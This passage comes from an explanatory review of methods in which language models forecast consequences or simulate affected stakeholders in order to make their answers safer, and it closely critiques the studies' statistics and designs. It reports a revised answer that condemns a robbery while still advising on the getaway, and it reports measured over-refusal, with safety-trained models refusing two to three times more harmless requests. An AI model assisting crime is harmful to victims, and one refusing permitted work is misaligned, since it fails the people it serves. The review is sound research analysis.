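where Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and so is too expensive to compute. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options, the probability of preferring y_w is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Since Z(x) depends only on the request, it cancels in the subtraction. The loss is minus the logarithm of what remains, so no separate reward model is necessary.

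At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the revised answer e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as it was under the reference, and the rejected one 1/148 as likely. The difference in the square brackets is then 10. With β = 0.1, the value that Sun and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log σ(1), or about 0.31. Over an answer of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 148 is an average change of under 2% per token.

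A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The loss also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

They expected the pairs to come from human preferences. In the Illinois system, the revised answer counts as preferred, presumably over the original draft, because it is the revision. Sun and colleagues don't describe a step in which a person or a model judge confirms that it is better. The forecast and the group concerns don't appear in the loss and affect training only through the wording of the revision, so a model could learn to add warnings in a certain style without getting better at foreseeing consequences.

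### Results against other methods

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 100 prompts from each of the safety datasets AdvBench, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They alternated the order of the answers and averaged the results. AdvBench and PKU-SafeRLHF were also used in the MATRIX tests. WildGuardMix is newer and includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, often inside a long story, to get past a model's safety training.

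The table gives win/tie/lose percentages for the Illinois system. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Best-of-N generates several answers and picks one.

| Comparison | AdvBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with forecasts, against chain-of-thought | 95/4/1 | 83/8/9 | 61/11/28 |
| Vicuna with forecasts, against best-of-N | 95/3/2 | 77/10/13 | 52/17/31 |
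| Vicuna with forecasts, against debate | 92/6/2 | 76/10/14 | 54/21/25 |
| GPT-4o-mini with forecasts, against chain-of-thought | 99/0/1 | 71/6/23 | 55/4/41 |
| GPT-4o-mini with forecasts, against best-of-N | 99/1/0 | 62/20/18 | 52/9/39 |
| GPT-4o-mini with forecasts, against debate | 99/1/0 | 61/21/18 | 50/11/39 |
| Fine-tuned model, against self-refinement with debate | 33/61/6 | 57/32/11 | 36/43/21 |
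| Fine-tuned model, against AI preference feedback | 33/64/3 | 72/22/6 | 42/41/17 |

The Vicuna results are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini wrote the forecasts. The competing methods probably ran on Vicuna alone, in which case the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of forecasting from the benefit of help from a better model. The runs in which GPT-4o-mini both answered and forecast avoid this problem, so they are more informative. On the two harder datasets, forecasting's lead over debate (wins minus losses) is smaller in these runs than in the Vicuna runs, at 43 points instead of 62 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 11 instead of 29 on WildGuardMix.

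The lead on AdvBench grew to 99 points, which is odd for a model with safety training. AdvBench consists of short, openly harmful instructions, and GPT-4o-mini probably refuses most of them on its own. If so, GPT-4o was mostly comparing refusals, and its preference for the ones that explained the consequences is weak evidence about safety, as in the volunteers' comparison of MATRIX with GPT-4. The fine-tuned model tied in more than 60% of its AdvBench comparisons, as one would expect if both models refused.

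Sun and colleagues summarise their results as an average win rate above 70% against the strongest baseline. Against debate, the average is 74% for Vicuna and 70% for GPT-4o-mini, but high win rates on AdvBench raise both averages considerably. Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker results on WildGuardMix to long fictional framing, which makes it hard for the forecaster to identify what the user would actually do.

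The order in which the model explores consequences seems to make little difference to the benefit. In a variant, the model followed one chain of events until it reached something unlikely, then backtracked to the most likely event and continued from there. With Vicuna, this version scored 94/4/2, 75/20/5 and 53/18/29 against debate.

### How much 100 prompts can show

With only 100 prompts, chance can produce a sizeable lead. Take the comparison between GPT-4o-mini with forecasts and debate on WildGuardMix, where the result was 50/11/39 and the lead 11 points. Score each win as 1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. The standard error of the average score is

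√[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n] = √[(0.50 + 0.39 − 0.11²) / 100] ≈ 0.094,

where w and l are the shares of wins and losses and n is the number of prompts. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 18 points. The true lead could therefore be anywhere from about −7 to +29 points, and debate might be the better method.

The same calculation gives 14 ± 19 points against chain-of-thought on WildGuardMix and 13 ± 19 against best-of-N, so neither lead is clearly above zero. All three comparisons point the same way, but they appear to share the same prompts and the same answers from the Illinois system, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. If the proportions stayed the same, distinguishing an 11-point lead from zero would take about 280 prompts.

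This objection does not apply to the larger leads. The 43-point lead on PKU-SafeRLHF has an interval of about ±15 points, and Vicuna's 29-point lead on WildGuardMix has one of about ±16. However, these intervals account only for chance in which prompts the team drew. If GPT-4o is biased toward long answers that mention consequences, using more prompts would measure that bias more precisely but would not remove it.

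### Harms that aren't obvious from the request

The datasets above contain mostly requests that are obviously harmful, but the Illinois system is meant for requests that look innocent. Sun and colleagues therefore built a set of 100 prompts about education, work, housing, relationships and community life. None is openly harmful, but acting on a model's answer could still lead to harm. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and people checked them. The landlord's request would fit in this set.

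Each method has to classify the prompts in this set as indirectly harmful or not, and the team reports that forecasting improved accuracy by over 20%. This shows that forecasting helps a model notice a problem. The team did not compare answers on this set, so the result does not show that the model then gives the landlord a better rule.

The labels are also a concern. A language model first wrote chains of possible long-term consequences for each prompt. Annotators checked whether the chains led to plausible harms, then labelled the prompt using both the chains and their own knowledge. The method being tested also generates chains of consequences. If annotators would have judged a prompt harmless without seeing a chain, this procedure pushes the label towards what a forecasting model would find. Having a second group label the prompts without seeing any chains would show how large this effect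 is.

The score also depends on the mix of labels. The team describes the set as 100 scenarios of indirect harm. If nearly all the prompts are labeled harmful, a method that flags every prompt will score close to 100%, and a system that searches for bad consequences already leans that way. The set would need a good number of harmless prompts of the same kind to show whether a method foresees harm or just flags everything.

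### The Dieselgate test

To check whether the forecasts resemble real events, Sun and colleagues used the Volkswagen emissions scandal, known as Dieselgate. Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. The team wrote a request from an automotive engineer who wants help designing such software, leaving out the year, the company and other identifying names. The model's first answer began to explain how to build it. The forecast then included investigations by the authorities and public outcry, and the model strongly advised against the plan in its revised answer.

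Removing the names probably doesn't stop the model from recalling such a famous case. Very few stories involve cars that behave differently during emissions tests, and the scandal broke in 2015, long before GPT-4o-mini was trained. The team could have asked the forecasting model which real event the request resembled, but they report no such check. They could also have used an event from after the model's training, or a scandal that received little press coverage.

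Remembering Dieselgate would make a deployed model a more useful adviser. But if the model relied on recall in this test, the result shows only that it can apply a known story to a matching request, and is no evidence that it can foresee the results of advice nobody has tried. The predictions are also generic, since investigations and outcry would follow almost any corporate fraud that came to light.

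Sun and colleagues say the revised answer highlights the plan's legal and reputational risks, which fall mainly on the company. The people who breathe the extra exhaust don't appear in the published parts of the forecast and revision. A company lawyer would have raised the same points without speaking to any of the affected groups.

### Good objections and a bad revision

The system can also fail when it revises the answer, after it has forecast the effects. In one of the team's examples, a user who plans to rob a shop asks about the getaway driver. The draft starts with a refusal but then gives advice anyway. The system predicts negative effects on the police, local residents and vulnerable young people, and Sun and colleagues judge this feedback reasonable. The revised answer calls robbery a serious crime and urges the user to reconsider, but it still gives advice on the getaway.

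The team suggests that the Vicuna model was too weak to act on the feedback and that better reasoning training might help. This is plausible, since a stronger model would be less likely to condemn a crime and assist with it in the same answer. The example still shows that the objections and the answer need separate quality checks. It also shows the weakness in the training step, because using this request for DPO would mark the revised answer as preferred and train the model to imitate an answer that helps a robber.

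The groups in these examples are rather broad, and the printed lists leave out people with more at stake than those they include. The printed list for the robbery, which is cut short, doesn't include the shop worker who would face the robber. In another example, a user wants to frame someone for a crime, and the printed feedback covers the user, who could face legal trouble, and "society at large". The system predicted psychological harm to victims as an event, but the printed groups don't include the wrongly accused person.

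### What the experiments leave out

In every run that Sun and colleagues report in the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the revising model receives both the event forecast and the group feedback. The forecast may be responsible for the whole improvement, with the groups adding only length, or the groups may be what makes the forecast useful. A run with the forecast alone is the most important missing experiment for simulated stakeholder critique, and it would have been easy to do, since it only requires deleting the group feedback before the revision.

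The quality of the forecasts is also uncertain. The team classed 71.6% of the errors they found in the predicted sequences as causal, meaning that an event didn't properly follow from an earlier one. Logical inconsistencies made up 16.2%, errors of timing 5.4%, factual errors 1.4% and other errors 5.4%. These are shares of the errors found, so calculating an error rate would also require the number of events the team inspected. The percentages would fit a total of 74 errors, 53 of them causal, which would be a high rate in a sample of 100 events but a low one in a sample of 10,000.

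Causal errors are especially harmful here because they carry through to every later step. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that a screening rule will cause a rent strike, the model will go on to describe how tenants feel about the strike. That description may be realistic and still be irrelevant to the draft.

The experiments also don't measure excessive refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. A forecasting system seems especially prone to it, because almost any advice can lead to something bad within three steps and the system selects events partly for their severity. For example, a recipe could lead to an allergic reaction, a hospital stay and a lawsuit. A cautious model might respond by adding a sensible note about nuts, but it might also decline to share the recipe. Win rates on safety datasets reward caution, so they would hardly reflect such refusals.

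### Teaching models about consequences without stakeholders

Some later work trains models to think about consequences but has no step that describes or imitates affected groups. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that safety-trained models react to alarming words instead of likely outcomes. Such a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process but help with a dangerous request that is innocently worded. The team built a test of 600 requests that vary wording and likely outcome separately, and produced 4,000 training examples in which a larger model reasons about the consequences of a request before answering it.

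Unlike the Illinois study, this one includes controls that use the same pool of prompts. One control replaces reasoning about consequences with ordinary safety reasoning, and another has the answers without any reasoning. The table shows how often the models answered dangerous requests that were worded innocently and how often they refused harmless requests that were worded alarmingly. Lower rates are better for both.

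| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: dangerous answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless refused | Mistral-7B: dangerous answered | Mistral-7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

All three kinds of training made the models much safer but also much more likely to refuse requests. After consequence training, Qwen refused about twice as many harmless requests as before, and Mistral about three times as many. A study that measured only safety would have missed the increase in refusals.

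Consequence reasoning did better than ordinary safety reasoning on every measure in the table, but only by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points, so most of the change came from safety training in general. Even this small difference may have another cause, because Wu and colleagues report using a much larger model to write the consequence reasoning than to write the ordinary kind. Over-refusal was also less of a problem on XSTest, an outside test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After consequence training, the share that Qwen answered rose from 65.6% to 70.6%, while Mistral's fell from 70.7% to 67.9%.

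The team also tried prompting the untrained models to focus on consequences. When attackers rephrased harmful requests persuasively, Qwen complied with 72.8% of them under an ordinary prompt, 35.0% under a prompt about safety and 27.0% under a prompt about consequences. The consequence prompt was no better than the safety prompt against two other kinds of attack. Still, one instruction achieved a good part of the possible gain, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for 39 forecast events and 15 critiques.

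Their analysis of the models' internal activity suggests why. Simple classifiers could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones almost perfectly using Qwen's middle layers, even when the wording was misleading, yet the model's answers didn't consistently reflect the distinction. If a model already represents the danger, a reminder may be enough to make its answers reflect it, and it makes little difference whether the reminder is a rule, a forecast or a worried neighbour's objection.

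Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OOD-MMSafe*, found something similar with models that handle both images and text. Each of their 455 test cases pairs an innocent question with a picture of a situation where following the obvious answer would create a hazard. GPT-5.1 missed the risk in 34.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 29.7%. These rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the team kept cases on which leading models had failed. When they rewrote the questions to express malicious intent, GPT-5.1 missed only 1.5% of the risks. When the prompt included a written safety policy for the relevant type of harm, it missed 7.7%.

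They then trained two small models to behave as they would with the policy in view, even when it was absent. The training signal compares the probability that the model gives each token with and without the policy, and rewards safe answers more for wording that the policy makes more likely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 82.6% of the risks before this training and 7.3% afterwards, while Qwen3-VL-4B went from 67.5% to 5.7%. Both models also stopped giving answers that the judges rated as entirely unhelpful. About a quarter of the training examples came from the same process as the test, which probably makes these results look better than they should, but the models also improved on two safety tests from other teams.

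Wen and colleagues also give a reason for caution about DPO. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with DPO on two existing preference datasets, and the share of risks it missed rose from 67.5% to 69.0% with one and 78.7% with the other. Punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities had shifted most, which suggests the model was learning the format of the preferred answers more than their content. The Illinois pairs differ in that their preferred answers at least mention consequences, but these revisions also have a recognisable format that a model could copy.

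### What the groups might add

In these studies, written policies, general reasoning about consequences and even a one-line reminder all made models safer without describing any affected group. Stakeholder methods therefore have strong alternatives to improve on. None of the teams compared its method with the Illinois system, so group feedback might still work better than any of them. But there is little reason to expect this for harms that a model can already identify.

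Naming the affected groups should matter more when the same advice helps some people and hurts others. A forecast for Medicare Part D might correctly predict that medicines become cheaper for older people on average, which wouldn't violate a written policy against harm. A prompt about people on low incomes directs the model to effects that may not show up in the average. Similarly, the landlord's rule doesn't harm most applicants. The group descriptions might also help with the revision, as the refugee's offer of payslips did in the landlord example. The Illinois prompt, which asks for a group's specific experience, could in principle produce such details.

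An experiment could test this by mixing requests of that kind with harmless ones. The first version of the system would revise its draft using only the event forecast. The second would use the forecast and group descriptions, cut to the same total length. The third would also name the groups before ranking the events, so that a danger to only a few people could still be selected. If considering the groups is worth the 20 extra calls (five to name them and 15 for the critiques), the second and third versions should protect the minority who stand to lose better than the first does, without refusing more of the harmless requests.

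## Imagined readers who prompt a rewrite or choose between drafts

MATRIX and the event forecasts simulate what happens after someone acts on an answer. In a simpler approach, the model imagines only how various readers would react to the text. Their reactions either prompt a rewrite or determine which of several drafts to use.

### Imagining a reader's feelings before rewriting

In perspective-taking prompting, a model imagines how different readers would feel about a draft, then rewrites it to account for those feelings. Xu, Zhou and colleagues proposed the method in *Walking in Others' Shoes* (2024) to reduce toxicity and bias in what models write. It needs no scene or forecast, so it should take far less computation than either of the systems above.

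An imagined reader is best at catching harm done by the wording itself. Suppose the chatbot tells the landlord that people without a rental history usually have something to hide. An imagined refugee would feel accused, and the rewrite would drop the remark. But the three-year rule would probably survive, because nothing in it is rude. A real refugee will probably never read the landlord's chat, but the rule would still hurt her, however politely the chatbot phrased it.

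A gentler rewrite also wouldn't show that the imagined feelings were accurate, which only reactions from real members of the groups can test.

### Comparing imagined readers with real annotators

Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) ran such a test in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*. They used a perspective-taking prompt in the style of Xu and colleagues, but had the model judge existing posts instead of rewriting its own drafts. The posts came from Social Bias Frames, a collection of about 44,000 social media posts with offensiveness ratings and details about the raters.

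The team chose eight combinations of gender and race with more than 400 ratings each: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women, and Asian, Hispanic, Native and white men. The number of ratings ranges from 471 by Native men to 32,125 by white women. The groups don't include Black men or disabled people. A later section covers disabled people's ratings of ableist language.

They compared four prompts. The default prompt describes the model as an expert in linguistic analysis and mentions no group. The persona prompt asks the model to imagine that it is, for example, an Asian woman, and to consider how she would feel about the post. For the optimised persona prompt, GPT-4o repeatedly revised the wording for each group and model, using a sample of the group's real ratings to see which version was most accurate. The last prompt replaces the group's name with a "value profile", a description of the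 group's values that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from 14 rated posts.

The team ran these prompts on eight open models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and versions of all four with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Pairing each model with each group gave 64 comparisons. The plain persona prompt was significantly more accurate than the default in 34 of them and significantly less accurate in seven. The optimised prompt did better in 43 and worse in five, and the value profile did better in 42 and worse in eight.

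Telling a model whose reaction to imagine usually helps, but it can make the match worse. With the small Llama model, the plain persona prompt improved the match for seven of the eight groups and worsened it for none, but with the reasoning version of the same model, it worsened the match for five groups and improved it for none.

### Where the match is weak

The table shows how well the largest Llama model matched each group. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged posts that were offensive to the group with the share of those offensive posts that the model flagged. The ensemble column is for a method described below. The last column gives the F1 score of a rule that flags every post, calculated from each group's share of offensive ratings. This calculation assumes the published scores are for the offensive class, as is usual.

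| Group | Default prompt | Persona prompt | Ensemble | Flag every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Asian women | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Black women | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic men | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic women | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Native men | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| White men | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
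| White women | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

For Asian and Native men, the model's predictions clearly contain some information about which posts the annotators found offensive. For Black and Hispanic women, it scores about the same as a rule that ignores the content of the posts. F1 doesn't count harmless posts that the model correctly passes, so the model is probably more useful than this comparison suggests. But a developer who saw only the score of 0.74 for Hispanic women might think the simulation was working well.

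Hispanic women were the hardest group for the models to match with every kind of persona. The value profile made six of the eight models worse at matching them and improved none. Hispanic women rated 65.4% of the posts they saw offensive, more than any other group, while Atil and colleagues found that the models called posts offensive less often when given a persona.

The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The prompts define a post as offensive if it could offend anyone, but the persona prompt has the model imagine how one particular person would feel. An imagined Hispanic woman might not feel hurt by a post that mocks Muslims, but a real annotator who followed the definition would still mark it as offensive. If so, the model was answering a narrower question than the annotators were, and its idea of how Hispanic women react could be more accurate than the scores suggest.

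### The gain from combining prompts

The team's best ensemble combines the yes-or-no verdicts that one model gives under the four prompts, using a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. Four verdicts can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier in effect learns which patterns usually mean that a given group would be offended. The ensemble was significantly better than the default prompt in 58 of the 64 pairings and worse in none. It was better than the plain persona prompt in 51 and worse in one.

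However, the classifier learns from real ratings. The team set aside 20% of each group's ratings to train it (about 820 for Hispanic women) and another 10% for validation. The optimised prompts and value profiles also depend on ratings by group members. Of these group-specific methods, only the plain persona prompt needs no ratings, and it was the weakest. A developer who simulates refugees because there are none to ask can therefore use only the weakest method. Collecting a few hundred ratings from refugees would allow a better one, but the developer would then have already consulted some of the people being simulated.

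### Simulated audiences that vote

The second design uses imagined readers to choose between finished drafts. Liu, Yen and colleagues built Explore-Generate-Simulate, a system to help people word a message so that it achieves their goal, and tested it with GPT-4 (*Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, 2023).

The model first writes four pieces of advice for the situation, one of them deliberately unorthodox. It then writes three drafts for each piece of advice and each pair of pieces, 30 in total. Next, it lists the stakeholders and weights each from 1 to 100 by relative importance. The prompt limits the list to stakeholders who "would have an influence on the main character's goal".

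For each stakeholder, the model also writes a profile and a question tied to that goal. When a chief executive launches a phone, for example, the simulated media outlets consider which presentation would lead them to cover it more. Each simulated stakeholder compares the drafts in pairs, with 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The system multiplies the points by the stakeholder's weight, and the draft with the highest total wins. Thirty drafts form 435 pairs, and the team ran each comparison three times, so every simulated stakeholder made 1,305 comparisons. This took two to four hours and cost about $15 at 2023 prices.

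The team wrote eight test scenarios:

- An airline spokesperson speaks to the press after a crash that killed two passengers.
- A chief executive launches a phone.
- A shopper haggles over a vase.
- A barista hopes for a tip.
- A woman shares a secret to get closer to a colleague.
- A student writes a dating profile.
- A teenager compliments a jacket he dislikes.
- A wife wants her husband to admit that he stays out too late.

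The 652 raters, recruited in Britain, scored the messages from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no effect on the speaker's goal. Each message received 20 ratings. GPT-4 wrote the message directly in one baseline and reasoned about the situation first in the other.

The table shows the mean ratings and how often the simulated stakeholders and the human raters preferred the same draft in a pair. Guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time.

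| Scenario | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Average of the 30 drafts | Chosen draft | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 6.83 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 7.95 | 63% |
| Phone launch | 5.73 | 5.95 | 6.03 | 7.05 | 67% |
| Haggling | 4.68 | 5.98 | 5.95 | 5.85 | 53% |
| Barista | 5.58 | 5.78 | 4.08 | 5.40 | 64% |
| Sharing a secret | 3.67 | 4.17 | 5.36 | 5.55 | 78% |
| Dating profile | 5.42 | 6.48 | 5.41 | 5.05 | 41% |
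| White lie | 6.12 | 6.02 | 6.75 | 6.70 | 43% |
| Marriage | 6.78 | 6.70 | 6.18 | 7.80 | 65% |
| Mean | 5.60 | 5.88 | 5.72 | 6.42 | 59% |

The means in the last row are recalculated because the ones Liu and colleagues published include a rerun of the haggling scenario, which counts it twice. Their means put the system's lead over direct answers at 0.94 points, and counting each scenario once gives 0.82. They also write that the system beat direct answers in every scenario, but in their figures it lost in the barista and dating profile scenarios.

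On average, the 30 drafts were hardly better than a direct answer, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing among them. This is encouraging for simulated audiences, but neither baseline involved choosing among drafts. The team also didn't test GPT-4 choosing from the same 30 without simulating an audience, which might have worked just as well.

A second experiment comes closer to that test and uses the behaviour of real readers. The team took 500 pairs of comments from five Reddit forums, in which one comment had at least three times as many upvotes as the other. GPT-4 picked the more popular comment 70.8% of the time without a reader profile and 72.3% with the profile of a typical forum reader, a difference that could be due to chance. A profile of a reader who likes funny comments raised accuracy on a cooking forum from 59.0% to 70.5%, but lowered it on a strictly moderated social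 science forum from 77.8% to 61.9%. A reader profile can therefore improve accuracy substantially if it fits the audience, but reduce it if it doesn't.

### Who the human raters were

The agreement figures in the table compare GPT-4's judgments with those of people who were also imagining how others would react. In the marriage scenario, the raters judged how likely they would be to admit fault "as the husband". For the plane crash, they estimated how public opinion would change, and the team didn't recruit relatives of crash victims. High agreement therefore shows that GPT-4's judgments about husbands are similar to those of British survey participants, but both could be wrong.

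Similar ratings often didn't fully explain why GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about which draft was better. When the human ratings of two drafts differed by at least one point, agreement rose to 91% for the shared secret but fell to 31% for the dating profile. The simulated readers of dating profiles seem to have had consistently different tastes from the raters.

In the vase case, the unorthodox advice was to offer the artisan publicity on social media in exchange for a discount. The simulated artisan favoured it, and the system chose a draft that used it. Human raters gave drafts with this offer an average score of 5.56, compared with 6.20 for drafts without it. When the team removed the offer and ran the vote again, agreement rose from 53% to 69% and the chosen draft scored 6.60. But the team needed the human ratings to find out which advice to remove, and an ordinary user wouldn't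 have them.

### How the weights can decide the vote

Only three of the eight scenarios had more than one simulated stakeholder, so the experiments barely test the weights. An invented example shows how much the weights can matter.

Suppose the landlord uses the system to write an advertisement. Draft A requires three years of local rental history. Draft B accepts payslips instead, and warns that the landlord will ring previous addresses. Draft C is like B, but promises to ask applicants before ringing anyone. A letting agent who wants as little work as possible prefers A to B and B to C. A recent refugee likes B and C equally and prefers both to A. A person leaving an abusive home prefers C to B and B to A. Each draft is compared with the other two, so it can earn up to 2 points from each voter.

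| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agent's points | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Refugee's points | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Points from the person leaving home | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with weights of 80, 40 and 5 | **160** | 145 | 70 |
| Total with weights of 80, 60 and 5 | 160 | **175** | 100 |
| Total with weights of 80, 60 and 90 | 160 | 260 | **270** |

With the first set of weights, the original rule wins, but raising the refugee's weight from 40 to 60 makes draft B win instead. A model could easily produce either number, and the prompt doesn't define what a difference of 20 should mean.

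The refugee has no preference between drafts B and C, so C wins only if the person leaving home has more weight than the agent. That is a demanding condition for one sentence that barely burdens the landlord. The vote records only the order of each person's preferences, so the agent's dislike of an extra email counts in the same way as someone else's fear of being found.

Liu and colleagues briefly consider other rules, including maximin, which picks the draft whose least satisfied stakeholder is best off. Here it would choose B and keep the phone call, because A and C each leave someone with 0 points. In the plane crash scenario, maximin picked the draft that human raters ranked 17th of 30, while the weighted sum picked the one they ranked first. Changing the voting formula doesn't settle what a developer should do when simulated stakeholders disagree about a risk.

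### Influence on the goal and exposure to harm

The person leaving an abusive home would probably not get a vote. If the landlord's goal is to let the flat quickly to someone who pays, and forty people want it, no single applicant has much influence on whether he succeeds. A model that followed the prompt could list the letting agent and the mortgage lender and leave out everyone the rule excludes. The agent's preference would then be enough to select draft A.

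This is a sensible way to help someone communicate, as Liu and colleagues intended, but a poor way to find people whom an answer could hurt, because they often have the least power over the person asking. In the plane crash scenario, the spokesperson wants to limit damage to the airline's reputation, so the victims' families count to the extent that they can affect that reputation.

Adding the people at risk to the list wouldn't be enough, because the question they are asked also serves the speaker. In the white lie scenario, the girl trying on the jacket is the audience, and her simulated counterpart picks the compliment she would enjoy more. She isn't asked whether she would rather hear the truth before buying the jacket. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to improve phishing emails. The intended victim would then receive the highest weight, because she has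 the most influence on the sender's goal, and the simulation would select the email she was most likely to believe.

To turn the system into a safety measure, a developer would have to change it so that the model lists people whom the message could harm, weights them by how severe the harm could be, and has each one say which draft would leave them worse off. These changes would be easy to make, since Liu and colleagues suggest letting users add audiences and edit weights. None of these studies has tested whether the resulting choices are safer.

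### Choosing a draft or revising it

Each simulated stakeholder in Explore-Generate-Simulate gives reasons before naming a preferred draft. The user can read these reasons as an explanation of the choice, but the system uses only the verdicts. If no draft promises to ask before phoning a previous address, the winning draft will leave the applicant exposed, however well a simulated applicant explains the danger. Writing more drafts helps only if one of them happens to include the precaution, whereas a model that revises can take it from the objection.

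The barista scenario shows the same limit with real ratings. Many of the drafts were bad, and the average score was 4.08. The vote picked a good one from this weak set, but its score of 5.40 was still below the 5.58 for GPT-4's direct answers. In a side experiment, drafts generated from words of encouragement instead of strategic advice averaged 5.84 without any vote.

Choosing between drafts limits the damage when the simulated readers are mistaken. The worst result came from the dating profile, where the chosen draft scored only 0.36 points below the average draft because every option was a reasonable profile. Rewriting to meet a mistaken objection could do more damage, since it can introduce faults that weren't in any draft, and none of the simulated readers has seen the new text.

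The two designs would work well together. A model could revise its draft using the stakeholders' reasons, then have the same stakeholders compare the revision with the original and keep whichever they consider less harmful. With three runs per comparison, each stakeholder would make three judgements instead of 1,305. The comparison would also provide the check that seems to be missing from the Illinois training data.

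## When simulated stakeholders disagree about a risk

Simulated stakeholders often disagree about whether an answer carries a risk. Some disagreements reflect a real conflict of interest, like the one between the refugee and the small landlord, while others arise only because a language model gave different answers to nearly the same question. A developer has to tell these apart before deciding whose objection should change the answer. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, counted disagreements among simulated stakeholders for three AI applications without separating the two kinds.

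### Listing groups and predicting their risks

The applications are an assistant that determines whether a patient needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle system, and a fraud detector that blocks customers' transactions. For each, GPT-4o listed three groups of users, three groups that the system affects directly, and three that it affects indirectly. The surgery list includes surgeons and radiologists, as well as patients with chronic conditions, family members and nurses. This is a better way to find people at risk than the audience lists in Explore-Generate-Simulate, because a group can be included without having any influence over the outcome.

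However, the team represents each group only by putting its name into a one-line description of the application, such as "surgeons using ai medical diagnosis assistant that determines if someone needs surgery". For groups that the system affects, the description ends with "that impacts" and the group's name. Risk Atlas Nexus, a tool from IBM, then uses a language model to infer which risks from a standard list apply to the description. The output is a prediction of what could go wrong when surgeons use the assistant, which may differ from what surgeons would worry about.

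Because models are sensitive to wording, the team generated six kinds of paraphrase of each description and ran the tool on them. If R(s, i) is the set of risks that the tool predicts for group s from paraphrase i, the system keeps

R*(s) = ⋂ R(s, i), over every i for which R(s, i) is not empty.

A risk counts for surgeons only if the tool predicted it for them from every paraphrase that produced any prediction. The full list of risks for an application contains everything the tool predicted for any group from any paraphrase. Any risk on that list that fails the test for surgeons counts as "not a risk" for them.

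The rule removes many unstable predictions, but it ignores paraphrases that produce no risks. If five paraphrases produce none and the sixth produces ten, all ten count as consistent. The paraphrases also don't always preserve the meaning. One reads "using an ai medical diagnosis assistant, surgeons determine if someone needs surgery". Here the surgeon makes the decision instead of the software, so some risks could reasonably disappear.

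### IF and DESPITE rules

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduces GloVE, the method that Yadav and colleagues use to explain why two groups differ. For each decision a model judge makes, another model lists concepts that support each possible verdict. A separate technique finds the words that most influenced the decision, and a checking model discards any concept that those words don't support. In one example, a judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation lists the cutting and the distressing imagery as reasons for the verdict, and the culinary context as a reason against it. GloVE then merges similar concepts from many decisions into general rules.

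A stakeholder's rule states that a risk applies IF certain considerations hold, DESPITE others that point the other way. In an invented example about the landlord's phone call, the call is a risk for a person leaving an abusive home IF it reveals where she is moving, DESPITE her having supplied the number. For a letting agent, it is not a risk IF the applicant supplied the number. The agent's rule treats the supplied number as the reason there is no risk, while the first rule treats it as a consideration that is outweighed.

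Yadav and colleagues look for such pairs by comparing each group's IF clause with the other's DESPITE clause and taking the higher of the two similarity scores. The revising model can use a match to identify what to fix. In this case, the landlord should ask before calling, because supplying a number isn't the same as agreeing to a call.

The similarity score compares sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a text is about, so two clauses on the same topic can match even if they don't address the same point. The rules may also be hard for people to use. Gajcin and colleagues asked 18 people from their organisation to predict a judge's verdicts using rules they were given for it. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those with an older method's rules were right 58% of the time. Guessing between "harmful" and "harmless" would be right about 50% of the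 time.

### Conflicts that chance could produce

Yadav and colleagues count a conflict whenever any two groups differ on a risk.

| Application | Groups | Risks on the list | Risks in conflict | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |

Fraud detection has eight groups because the team dropped a ninth, for which the tool predicted no risks. Keeping it could only have raised the number of conflicts, because it would have disagreed with the others about any risk that all eight shared.

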